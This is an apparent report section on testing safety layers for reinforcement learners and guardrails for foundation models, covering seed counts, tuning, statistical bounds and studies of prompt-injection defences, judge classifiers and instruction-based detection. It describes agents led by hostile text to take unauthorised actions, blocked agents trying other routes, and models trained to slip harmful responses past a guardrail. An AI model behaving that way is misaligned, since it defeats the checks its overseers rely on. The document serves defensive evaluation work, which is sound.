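As the number of learners grows, it becomes harder to conclude by luck that every learner passes, but easier to conclude that some learner is harmed. If a layer harms none of ten learners, there is still a 40 per cent chance that at least one appears harmed when each is tested at the 5 per cent level. Colas and colleagues recommend dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons.

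### Equal tuning budgets

Learners have settings, called hyperparameters, that the designer chooses before training, such as the size of the network or of each update. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) changed only the size of the policy network on a task with a hopping robot. PPO scored 2,790 with two layers of 64 units, but 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. TRPO scored 2,674 and 2,980 with the same two networks. Anyone who compared the two learners using only the larger network would have concluded that PPO was nearly useless on this task.

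Hyperparameter settings can reverse rankings among safe learners too. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 on a task of pushing a block past hazards, the rewards of three PPO-based safety methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of a method that had previously scored higher.

The largest recent study of tuning covers learners that train on a fixed set of recorded data. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained ten algorithms on 114 datasets and tuned each one extensively. Their versions scored substantially higher than ones built from the original code and published settings. The rankings also changed, with a learner called IQL overtaking another called BCQ across 49 datasets. Simple imitation of the recorded actions, which often ranks near the bottom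 in published results, became much more competitive. These learners never act during training, so the figures don't carry over directly to agents behind a safety layer, but the risk of mistaking poor tuning for a poor learner is the same.

In a crossed design, every cell needs its own tuning with the same budget. If the designers tune TD3 with their layer but use default settings without it, the measured effect includes the benefit of tuning. The best settings may also change once the layer is on. Reporting results with default settings helps too, because an engineer who reads that a layer works with any learner may expect to add it without retuning.

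Luck can also make tuned settings look better than they are. Suppose a team tries 30 equally good settings, with five seeds each and the same 15-point variation between seeds. The setting with the highest score will look about 14 points better than it is. Patterson and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the settings first, then running the chosen ones again with fresh seeds. The checklist in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) includes at least five tuning seeds, separate test seeds, and the same budget for every method. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends separating the tasks too, ideally by tuning on one set of games and evaluating on another, a practice that has become less common.

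### What a change of seed can do

Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on the running task HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and the difference between them was statistically significant (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). They also criticise the practice of reporting only the best few runs.

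There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and in some of them the two groups will look very different by luck. The demonstration proves that five seeds can mislead, and Colas and colleagues measured how often they do. They took 42 runs of DDPG, repeatedly drew two random groups, and counted how often a test declared the groups different. A test that works as intended would do this 5 per cent of the time. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages, did it slightly more often, and a test based on bootstrap resampling did it about 10 per cent of the time. In one of their examples, DDPG appeared to outperform an identical copy of itself, with p = 0.031.

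Fixing the random seed makes a run easier to repeat, but does not show what would happen with another seed. *ToolSearcher* (2026), a paper on training models to select tools, states in its conference checklist that error bars would require too much computation and that a fixed seed "ensures the reliability of our experiments". Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) also note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that a particular fixed seed may favour one algorithm over another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends measuring the variation between seeds and ensuring that conclusions do not depend on a single one.

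### How many seeds

The number of seeds needed depends on how much results vary between seeds (*σ*) and on the smallest difference worth detecting (Δ). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two averages at the 5 per cent level, each average needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 × (*σ* / Δ)² seeds.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for models that have already had some training, applies this calculation to its own results, which varied between seeds by about 5 percentage points. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of seeds needed. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain 99.

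Testing whether a layer's effect differs between two learners (an interaction) takes twice as many seeds per cell as testing for an effect of the same size on one learner. The effect on one learner is a difference between two averages, but the interaction involves four, which doubles the variance. With a standard deviation of 15 points across seeds, detecting a 10-point interaction takes 71 seeds per cell.

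That is now practical for some simulated tasks. On one robot-arm task, Tomilin and colleagues completed a full run in 13 minutes with PPO and 41 with SAC on a single graphics chip. At that speed, running all four cells with 71 seeds each would take a little over five days. The runs would take longer with a layer that solves an optimisation problem at every step.

Colas and colleagues demonstrated a power analysis, a calculation of how likely an experiment is to detect a real difference. They compared two versions of DDPG that explore in different ways. With five seeds, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, and the t-test found no significant difference (p = 0.1). If the true difference was as large as the measured one, an experiment with five seeds had a 51 per cent chance of missing it. With ten seeds, the chance would fall to 19 per cent. They then ran ten seeds and found a significant difference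 (p = 0.0037).

The calculation relies on an estimate of the standard deviation, and an estimate from five runs is often too low, sometimes by 40 per cent. In one example from Colas and colleagues, an error of that size leads researchers to choose 7 seeds when they need 17. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot study and more seeds afterwards than the formula gives. The difference seen in a small pilot is also unreliable, which is another reason to use the smallest difference that would matter to a user in the calculation.

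Some learners need more runs than others. On the 21 tasks where Tanaka and Mahmood could compare the learners fairly, the standard deviation of scores averaged 11.2 per cent of the scoring range for PPO and 6.6 per cent for SAC. As a rough guide, PPO would need about three times as many runs as SAC for an equally precise average.

Tomilin and colleagues trained eight learners with 20 seeds and measured how the confidence interval for the average narrowed as seeds were added. Its half-width was about 90 per cent of the average with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. They consider the gains from further seeds small and used ten in most experiments. That may be enough for an overall ranking, but an interval of 22 per cent either way would hide most of the effects discussed here. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first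 three runs happened to agree, which the researchers could not have known from those three runs alone.

### Averages, intervals and profiles

Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples from the results to see what a typical paper with three or five runs might have reported. The usual summary, the median score over games, varied so much that a dependable figure needed 50 to 100 runs, well above the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly thought sufficient. When the team artificially raised one algorithm's scores by 10 per cent, the median needed 100 runs to show the improvement reliably.

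They recommend the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of the scores. Suppose eight runs score 12, 65, 70, 74, 78, 80, 84 and 90. The ordinary mean is 69.1, pulled down by the failed run that scored 12. The interquartile mean is the average of 70, 74, 78 and 80, or 75.5. Outliers have little effect on it, and detecting an improvement with it takes far fewer runs than with the median.

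Agarwal and colleagues estimate uncertainty with a *stratified bootstrap*. The software draws runs at random from each game's results, allowing repeats, and computes the interquartile mean of the new sample. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the means form the interval. They found that this works well with as few as ten runs per game, but that the intervals are too narrow with three. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap below 20 runs. The two findings are consistent because Agarwal and colleagues pool 26 games, so ten runs per game give 260 scores to draw from. A team that tests a layer on one or two tasks has far fewer scores and should follow the stricter advice.

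A *performance profile* shows more than any single average. For every possible score, it plots the share of runs that did better. In the example above, seven of the eight runs score over 60, so the curve is at 87.5 per cent for that score. If one learner's curve is above another's everywhere, that learner is better by any reasonable summary. Curves often cross, and then the ranking depends on which summary the researchers choose.

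Agarwal and colleagues used these tools to re-examine published results on a set of robot-control tasks. Most of the algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on.

The interquartile mean is a poor summary of safety, however, because it discards the worst quarter of runs. If eight training runs have 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 40 and 60 violations, the ordinary mean is 12.5 and the interquartile mean is 0. Violations need separate statistics, including the number in the worst run and the share of runs with any violation.

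A confidence interval for the average doesn't describe bad runs. It shrinks as researchers add seeds, but the chance that the next run fails stays the same. Tanaka and Mahmood found that about 30 per cent of PPO runs failed on one pendulum task, and that a band of one standard deviation around the average missed the failures altogether. They suggest reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which takes many runs to estimate well.

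Confidence intervals also have to treat each training run as one observation. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) trained with eight seeds, tested each policy on 100 episodes, and states that its intervals cover episodes and not seeds. If the success rate is 80 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points between seeds, the standard error over eight seeds is 5.3 points. Treating all 800 episodes as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 points, which makes the interval nearly four times too narrow.

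### Reporting practice in 2025 and 2026

Agarwal and colleagues noted in 2021 that five or fewer runs had been common since DQN. Seed counts in work on safety layers still vary, from three in *Robust Shielding* and ProSh to 30 in the MountainCar study, though these are examples and not a survey of the field.

Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents. They warn that the same behaviour can get different scores when evaluators select different parts of a run or apply different rules, and that papers often publish scores without records that others can easily inspect. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) reviewed 168 papers on algorithms inspired by natural selection. Only 25 used automated tuning, and 62 provided code, data or similar material. These rates may be higher or lower in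 reinforcement learning.

Current guidance is fairly uniform. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) says authors should at least state the number of runs, the seeds and the hardware, describe their tuning, and tune the comparison methods the same way. Some safety papers already go further. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained every method with the same ten seeds, used a few short tests to pick one policy per seed, then evaluated each policy on 1,000 further episodes. Along with averages and intervals, it reports two figures that would reveal a single bad run hidden by an average: the safety rate of the worst seed and the largest violation in any episode.

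### When no run is unsafe

A table of zeros looks like strong evidence, but with few seeds it is compatible with frequent failure. Suppose that a share *p* of all training runs would produce an unsafe agent. The probability that *n* independent runs are all safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the data don't rule out at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this probability equal to 0.05:

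(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs, all safe | Highest compatible rate of unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If none of *n* seeds fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is close to 3/*n* for large *n*. Three safe seeds can't rule out a layer that fails in most training runs, and thirty, as in the MountainCar study, can't rule out a failure rate of nearly one in ten.

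Extra test episodes give a better estimate of how often the trained policies behave unsafely. If ten trained policies complete 1,000 episodes each without a violation, the rate of unsafe episodes for those policies is probably very low. But there were only ten training runs, so up to 26 per cent of future runs could still produce an unsafe policy.

The bound matters most for layers without a proof and for agents that have to stay safe after the layer is removed.

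In principle, the same formula applies to learners. If five learners were a random sample of all learners and every one passed, up to 45 per cent of learners could still fail. Lowering that figure to 5 per cent would take 59 learners, all passing.

But researchers pick popular learners with good code rather than drawing them at random. They often choose ones they had in mind when they designed the layer, which probably makes success more likely than in a random sample. Many learners are also closely related, so testing five may amount to only two or three independent tests. And nobody has defined the population of "all learners", which would have to include every variant and setting. The 45 per cent is best used to show how little a count of successes can establish.

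Choosing learners by how they work can reveal more than testing a large number of them. If a safety layer causes trouble mainly in known ways, such as a missing slope in the Q-function or the wrong action in PPO's update, then testing one well-chosen learner for each is more informative than testing ten picked for convenience. A new kind of learner still needs its own test, because it may fail in a way nobody has identified.

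### What a report should contain

A paper that claims a safety layer works with any learner should give:

- the exact claim (connection, safety, task performance, or safety after removal) and the results that would refute it, fixed before the experiment
- the learners, the reason for choosing each, and any learner that the researchers tried and dropped
- results for every learner with and without the layer, on every task, from the same code
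- the action that each learner records after a correction, and any penalty
- the number of settings tried in each cell, the tuning seeds, and results with default settings
- training length in steps, the number of seeds, and separate seeds for the final runs
- the layer's effect on each learner and the interaction, with intervals computed over training runs
- an equivalence test, or a lower limit on each learner's effect, if the claim is that no learner suffers
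- violations during training and afterwards, including the worst run, the largest violation, and the highest failure rate compatible with a count of zero
- the score of every individual run, along with the code, software versions and hardware

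## Guardrails applied to different foundation models

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data for use in many tasks, such as the language model behind a chatbot. A guardrail is a filter, classifier, instruction or rule system that engineers place around such a model, called the base model, to keep its inputs, outputs or actions within a policy. Most guardrails handle only the text going in and out, or the actions that the model requests. Designers can therefore say that their guardrails work with any base model, much as designers of safety layers say that theirs work with any learner.

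The terms match fairly well:

| Reinforcement learning | Foundation models |
|---|---|
| Learner | Base model |
| Safety layer | Guardrail |
| Violations | Harmful responses or actions that get through |
| Reward | Usefulness on ordinary requests |
| Result without the layer | Harm from the base model on its own |
| Seed | Training run of the base model, usually only one |

The main difference from PPO or TD3 is that a base model has normally finished training before anyone adds the guardrail. A safety layer corrects PPO or TD3 during learning, so each correction feeds into an update, but a blocked response changes nothing in a base model's network. Flat Q-functions and wrongly recorded actions therefore can't cause problems. But base models still differ in what they write, how well they follow instructions and which actions they choose, and a guardrail's success can depend on any of these.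 In this section, an agent is a program that lets a language model use tools such as email or a file system. When a guardrail blocks an agent's action, the refusal message becomes part of the text the model reads, and the model may try another route within the same task.

Update rules matter again if developers use the guardrail to train the base model, for instance by rewarding every response that passes. Suppose they train with PPO and the guardrail replaces a harmful response with a refusal. If the software records the refusal as the model's own text, PPO makes the error described earlier for executed actions, because the model may have given that refusal a tiny probability. Such training can also push the model toward harmful responses that the guardrail misses, since those are rewarded too. Testing the guardrail on the original model would then be poor evidence of how well it works on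 the retrained one.

### Reading text, instructing the model and enforcing rules

*Text classifiers* label a request or a response as safe or unsafe. An input classifier processes only the request, so its label doesn't depend on the base model. An output classifier processes the base model's response, so a new base model gives it different text to classify.

*Instructions* are sentences that engineers add to the base model's prompt to tell it what to refuse or check. The base model has to carry them out itself, so this approach is the most vulnerable to a change of model.

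*Action rules* check each tool call before it takes effect, just as a replacement shield checks each of a robot's moves. If a rule depends only on the proposed call, its result is the same whichever model proposed that call.

Even an input classifier, whose verdicts don't depend on the model, can have very different effects on different models. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful requests, model A on its own would answer 400 and model B would answer 20. If the classifier blocks 90 per cent of the requests each model would have answered, it prevents 360 harmful answers from A, leaving 40, and 18 from B, leaving 2. But it may prevent none from B if the 20 requests that B's training fails to stop are also ones the classifier misses.

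### Classifiers that judge another model's writing

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson et al., 2025) tested whether harmless background text changes a guardrail's verdict. The study used three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers, and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models instructed to act as classifiers. Eight language models from four families wrote 54,179 responses to harmful requests, with Wikipedia passages as source material. Each guardrail judged every response twice, once with the request alone and once with the request and the passages. Because the response was the same both times, the verdict should not have changed.

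The verdict changed in 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the guardrail, and in 8.4 per cent on average. The researchers checked 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and found that 64 per cent had gone from right to wrong.

How often verdicts changed also depended on which model wrote the response, and the ranking of the models varied with the guardrail. Responses from Google's Gemma-7B-it had the lowest rate of changed verdicts with Llama Guard 2 and 4, but the highest with gpt-oss-20B. As with interactions between learners and safety layers, this means that whether a base model is easy or hard to guard depends on the guardrail. Missing data can't explain the pattern, because only 181 of the 54,360 expected responses (6,795 requests to each of eight models) are missing.

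However, the rate of changed verdicts does not measure how often a guardrail is wrong, since a guardrail that called everything safe would have a rate of zero. Six of the eight writing models date from 2023 or 2024, so current models may differ from one another more or less than these do.

*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, includes a crossed test that uses three Arabic language models as both writers and judges. The judges sorted responses into refusals, safe answers, controversial answers and unsafe answers. The table shows the percentage of responses on which each judge agreed with the human label, with 480 responses from each writer.

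| Judge | Responses by ALLaM 2 | Responses by Fanar 2 | Responses by Karnak 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 57.3 | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| Fanar 2 | 37.1 | 38.3 | 65.6 |
| Karnak 1 | 62.1 | 57.5 | 58.3 |

Fanar 2 judged 65.6 per cent of Karnak 1's responses correctly but only 38.3 per cent of its own. Each figure is based on 480 responses, so chance accounts for only a few points of the gap. ALLaM 2 was most accurate on its own responses but Fanar 2 was not, so the judges don't always do best on their own writing.

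The gap may arise because Karnak 1 produced more unsafe responses than the other two models, not because Fanar 2 is better at judging its writing. A judge that labels too many responses unsafe will appear more accurate on a model whose responses are often unsafe. For example, a hypothetical judge might recognise 90 per cent of unsafe responses and 30 per cent of safe ones, whichever model wrote them. It would be right 66 per cent of the time if 60 per cent of a model's responses were unsafe, but 39 per cent of the time if 15 per cent were. Overall accuracy can therefore vary with the base model even if the judge's error rates on safe and unsafe responses are the same for every model. Reporting those two error rates separately would avoid this problem.

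The choice of guardrail can also reverse a ranking of base models. Across the full benchmark of 49,620 prompts, the classifier Qwen3Guard flagged 19.8 per cent of Karnak 1's responses, 9.2 per cent of Fanar 2's and 4.4 per cent of ALLaM 2's. PolyGuard, another classifier, flagged 0.8, 1.7 and 2.0 per cent, the opposite order. Human labels support Qwen3Guard's ranking. In a labelled sample of 1,440 responses, Qwen3Guard found 89.0 per cent of the unsafe ones and PolyGuard found 6.7 per cent. A team that used PolyGuard both as its guardrail and as its measure of harm would have concluded that Karnak 1 was the safest of the three models. A majority vote of three classifiers found only 28.5 per cent of the unsafe responses, because the two weak classifiers could outvote Qwen3Guard.

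Writing style is one likely reason why an output classifier's accuracy varies with the base model. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of style by having a language model rewrite each of 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news and as a story. Human labels hardly changed. But a classifier from the HarmBench project missed 36 per cent of the harmful responses in story form, compared with 12 per cent of the originals. The miss rate also rose from 50 to 70 per cent for ShieldGemma and from 2 to 12 per cent for WildGuard, but fell from 4 to 2 per cent for Llama Guard 3.

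The HarmBench classifier's rise amounts to 12 of the 50 harmful responses, which is probably too many to be chance. WildGuard's rise amounts to only five. The study shows that style alone can change a verdict, but it doesn't measure how much base models differ in style without style instructions.

The format of the text also matters. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report in *UNIGUARD* that guardrails trained on single requests or responses often fail when the same case appears in another format, such as a log of an agent's actions. They trained a small guardrail on 1,000 cases, each in several formats. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe cases found with the share of alarms that were correct, rose by an average of 45 points on three test sets with unfamiliar formats. Its scores on ordinary requests and responses barely changed.

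Pham and colleagues found that the confidence scores of public guardrails can be badly wrong in a new format. A rule such as "block anything above 80 per cent" may therefore need a new threshold when engineers move a guardrail from a chatbot to an agent, even if the base model stays the same.

### An instruction tuned on one model

*AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that grade student essays. Some students add text meant to win them a higher mark, and the defence is an instruction that tells the model to look for it. The researchers used software to rewrite this instruction over eight rounds, keeping the versions that worked best with GPT-4.1-mini. They then gave the final version unchanged to three other models. The table shows the percentage of 143 manipulated essays that each model detected, averaged over three runs.

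| Model | First version | Tuned version | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (used for tuning) | 8 | 84 | 76 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 62 | 98 | 36 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 4 | 39 | 35 |

Liu and colleagues describe this as "strong transferability". That is fair for Gemini-2.5-flash, but GPT-4.1-nano still missed 85 per cent of the manipulated essays. Gemini-2.5-flash did best with the tuned version largely because it had already detected 62 per cent of the manipulated essays with the first version. Tuning helped it about as much as it helped Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, which ended 59 points lower.

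With the tuned instruction, the two weakest models flagged none of the 100 honest essays, so all their errors were missed manipulations. GPT-4.1-mini flagged 11 per cent of them. The false-alarm rate for Gemini-2.5-flash is uncertain because the paper lists it under the name Gemini-2.0-flash. If that name is a mistake, the model flagged 49 per cent of honest essays with the round-two version and 8 per cent with the final one. Its detection rate was already 90 per cent in round two, but that is worth little with so many false alarms.

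The researchers also ran the whole tuning process separately on other models. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite detected 89 per cent of manipulated essays with an instruction tuned on it for four rounds, compared with 21 per cent with the instruction tuned for four rounds on GPT-4.1-mini. So the model was capable of the task but needed different wording. However, false positives also rose, to 19 per cent of honest essays. For GPT-4.1-nano, separate tuning raised detection only from 7 to 34 per cent, which suggests that the model itself was the main obstacle. The tuning method works with more models than any single instruction it produces, so a designer who claims that a defence works with any model should specify whether the claim is about the method or the instruction.

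LLaMA 3.1 Guard, a separate classifier, detected 61 per cent of the manipulated essays. It reads only the essay, so its detection rate doesn't depend on which model does the grading. The tuned instruction did better than the classifier with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash, but much worse with the other two models.

### One defence for agents, nine models

In *CAITLYN*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026) present an "agent-agnostic" defence for agents. The defence scans the text an agent takes in, first with fixed patterns and then with a language model, and blocks whatever it classifies as hostile. They tested it with nine models on 240 tasks. In the table, attack success is the percentage of tasks in which the agent took an unauthorised action, and usefulness is the percentage it completed safely.

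| Model | Attack success | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 60.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 1.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 0.4 | 59.2 |
| Claude-Fable-5 | 0.0 | 55.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.3 | 49.2 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 0.0 | 45.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.0 | 37.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.4 | 25.8 |

Attack success never exceeded 3.3 per cent, while usefulness varied by a factor of more than two. Liang and colleagues conclude that the protection "is not tied to any particular model". The low rates are encouraging, but the experiment included no runs without the defence, so it can't establish how much of the protection the defence provided. Some of these models might have resisted most of the attacks unaided.

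Liang and colleagues also changed the agent's model and the defence's model at the same time. Low task completion with Qwen3.8-Max could therefore be due to a weak agent or a defence that blocked too much. They blame the agent's ability, which is plausible but untested, because the task set includes no harmless tasks on which to count false alarms.

A better design would vary the agent model and the defence model separately. Pairing each of nine agent models with each of nine defence models, and also running each agent model without the defence, gives 90 combinations. Testing each combination on 240 tasks would take 21,600 runs and cost about $420 at the paper's reported average cost per task. Cost is therefore a poor reason to omit these runs, or at least those without the defence.

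Liang and colleagues ran a crossed test of agent programs that all used the same language model. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on tasks from the ASPI benchmark. Tool Filter is a simple rule that blocks high-risk actions such as sending email or running system commands.

| Agent program | No defence | Tool Filter | CAITLYN |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 5.4 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
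| Codex | 8.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Pi | 19.4 | 11.8 | 2.2 |
| Hermes | 14.0 | 10.8 | 1.1 |
| OpenClaw | 12.9 | 20.4 | 1.1 |

On the 240 tasks used for the nine models, CAITLYN cut successful attacks by between 82 and 91 per cent with each of the five programs. This is much better evidence of generality than the nine-model table, because each program was also tested without the defence. However, CAITLYN blocked between 12.9 and 19.4 per cent of harmless tasks on ASPI.

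Tool Filter appears to help Pi and harm OpenClaw. Judging from the percentages, there were 93 attack tasks, so each change amounts to seven tasks and could easily be due to chance. OpenCode also received the hostile text through a tool, while at least three of the other programs received it as part of the prompt, so differences between programs may be due to the format.

Other work also suggests that a defence can lose its effect on a new model. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports a defence that lowered attack success on one open model but not on a second.

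### Rules on actions and the shield's guarantee

A shield's safety proof covers every policy, so it doesn't depend on which learners were tested. Some action rules allow a similar argument. Suppose an office assistant may send email only to addresses in the company directory, and every email must pass through a program that checks the address. Then the assistant can't email an outsider directly, whichever base model it uses, including models not yet built. Engineers need to check that the program works and that nothing bypasses it, but they don't need to test it with several base models.

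The address rule is the closest match to a shield among the guardrails described here, though it protects against much less. A shield accounts for what an action could lead to later, as with the valve on the water tank, while the address rule checks each email separately. If a colleague's mailbox automatically forwards messages outside the company, the assistant can obey the rule and still leak a document. The rule also doesn't check the email's content, so it doesn't stop the assistant from sending dangerous advice to a colleague.

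With Tool Filter, attack success ranged from 4.3 to 20.4 per cent across the five programs, so the filter did not stop every harmful action. Either its list of forbidden actions left out some that the benchmark counts as harmful, or some actions never passed through it. The first would violate the shield proof's premise that the model is complete, and the second would violate its premise that the layer checks everything.

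Even a good check can fail the second premise because of an engineering decision. By default, CAITLYN lets content through if its scan crashes or times out, so that a fault in the defence doesn't stop the agent from working. This is reasonable for convenience, but it rules out a guarantee. It may also make the defence depend on the model in a new way, since a slower model behind the defence is more likely to time out.

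Some action checks use the base model's own behaviour. When an agent proposes a tool call, *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the model choose again after reading a version of the outside text with anything resembling a command weakened. The model should repeat a call that serves the user's request, but not one that the outside text provoked. Across four models and two benchmarks, no attack from a fixed set succeeded, and usefulness fell by about 3 per cent. The agent processed about twice as much text as it did without the defence.

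The same result on four models is good evidence that the method isn't specific to one of them. But the verdict depends on what the base model does the second time, so a model that chooses erratically could cause false alarms or hide a problem. He and colleagues state that their method is "not provably robust". When attackers could adapt to it, 6.6 per cent of attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5 to 82.0 per cent for the rival defences in that test.

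He and colleagues also tested CaMeL, a system that constrains the agent by design (and is unrelated to the CAMEL method for TD3 described earlier). CaMeL plans the agent's steps before the agent reads any outside text, so the text can't add steps to the plan. No fixed attack succeeded against it either, but usefulness fell by about 20 per cent, and the agent processed about five times as much text. The rover that kept turning back for fuel similarly lost some usefulness in exchange for safety. A fixed plan works better for tasks such as paying a known invoice than for tasks in which each step depends on what the agent finds.

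For CaMeL and similar systems, the fixed plan is a better reason to expect safety with a new base model than the finding that no tested attack succeeded. That finding covers only the attacks in the test set, while the constraint on the plan also applies to other attacks, as long as the software enforces it correctly. The agent's usefulness still depends on the base model, which has to write a good plan without seeing the material it will work with.

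### Test methods that carry over

Crossed tests apply directly to foundation models. Engineers can run each base model with and without the guardrail on the same requests, then compare the guardrail's effects across models using the methods described for learners. If the guardrail contains its own language model, they should keep that model fixed while they change the base model.

Reporting the worst case matters as much here as it does for learners. The tuned instruction from Liu and colleagues detected 59 per cent of manipulated essays on average over the four models, but only 15 per cent with GPT-4.1-nano. An engineer who may later switch to a cheaper model needs to see the lowest figure. The same applies to styles and formats, since an average over bullet points, news and stories would hide most of the HarmBench classifier's trouble with stories.

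Tests should also sample several responses to each request. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request can produce a harmless response one time and a harmful one the next. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model takes the most probable word each time. She et al. and Abdelnasser et al. both generated their responses at zero. This setting makes an experiment easier to repeat, but the experiment then examines only one response to each request, and people who use a chatbot at its normal settings will see others.

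Rare failures add up with heavy use. Suppose a base model responds harmfully to a certain request 2 per cent of the time, and the guardrail misses one in ten of those responses. A single use then fails with probability 0.002. If 1,000 people make the same request, the probability that at least one of them receives a harmful response is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

A test with one response per request would almost certainly miss this failure. As with training runs, it takes 299 safe responses to rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent for one request. Collecting that many is impractical for every request in a large benchmark but manageable for a few dozen of the most serious ones.

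Repeating the whole experiment is also useful. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran theirs twice, no pair of defences failed together more often than predicted by their baseline, which accounted for chance and shared difficulty. A third run lowered the baseline and put five pairs slightly above it. The differences were too small to support a conclusion either way, but stopping after two runs would have made the result look clearer than it was.

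Sampling one base model repeatedly is like running more test episodes with one trained policy, not like training with new seeds. Each base model comes from a single training run, and a second run of the same recipe might respond differently to the guardrail. Developers rarely release several runs, so guardrail tests usually can't measure this variation. The nine models in the CAITLYN experiment count as nine observations, however many tasks each one attempts. If they were a random sample of all models, nine successes would be compatible with failure on up to 28 per cent of models.

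### Where the comparison with learners breaks down

Many base models are closely related, so they are not a random sample. The eight writer models in the experiment by She and colleagues included three Llama, two Mistral and two gpt-oss models. Related models may share training data and writing style, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models.

A tester can get round this problem with learning algorithms by choosing ones whose update rules differ in known ways. Nobody has a comparable list of differences for base models. Those differences may come from training data and methods that companies keep private, and She et al. leave the reasons for the interaction they found as an open problem. A tester can vary the developer, size and style of the models, but can't be sure that these are the differences that matter.

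A guardrail can also perform differently on models from the same family. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano come from the same developer and generation, but the same instruction detected 84 per cent of manipulated essays with one and 15 per cent with the other.

**Version changes.** Unlike a learner whose code a researcher can keep and rerun years later, a hosted model can be changed by its provider without a change of name, and the engineer who built a guardrail around it may not notice. The gap between GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano suggests what could happen if a provider switched to a smaller model to save money. A test result for a hosted model therefore needs a date and, where the provider offers one, an exact version number. Engineers can also detect changes by running a fixed set of test requests on a schedule and watching for a sudden change in the rate of blocked responses.

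The guardrail may change as well. CAITLYN writes new detection rules in response to attacks it missed. In one test, an update that closed a gap in its coverage also raised the false alarm rate from 0.4 to 2.0 per cent. A team that uses such a system has to repeat its tests whenever the guardrail or the foundation model changes.

The designer of a shield can list the states that a robot must never enter, but nobody can write an equivalent list of harmful outputs for a base model that answers questions on any subject. Guardrails therefore rely on examples and general descriptions, which leave gaps. When Liang and colleagues built attacks unlike those their defence, CAITLYN, already covered, the attack success rate stayed between 72.5 and 80.0 per cent under every fixed defence, including the original version of CAITLYN. After CAITLYN had written four new rules from its failures, the rate fell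 by similar amounts with all three agent programs they tested, to about 39 per cent.

People also disagree about what counts as harmful. In *SalamahBench*, two experts labelled the same 1,440 responses under the same written policy and agreed on 85.8 per cent of them. A third expert settled the rest. A guardrail that matched one expert perfectly would therefore have disagreed with the other on about one response in seven.
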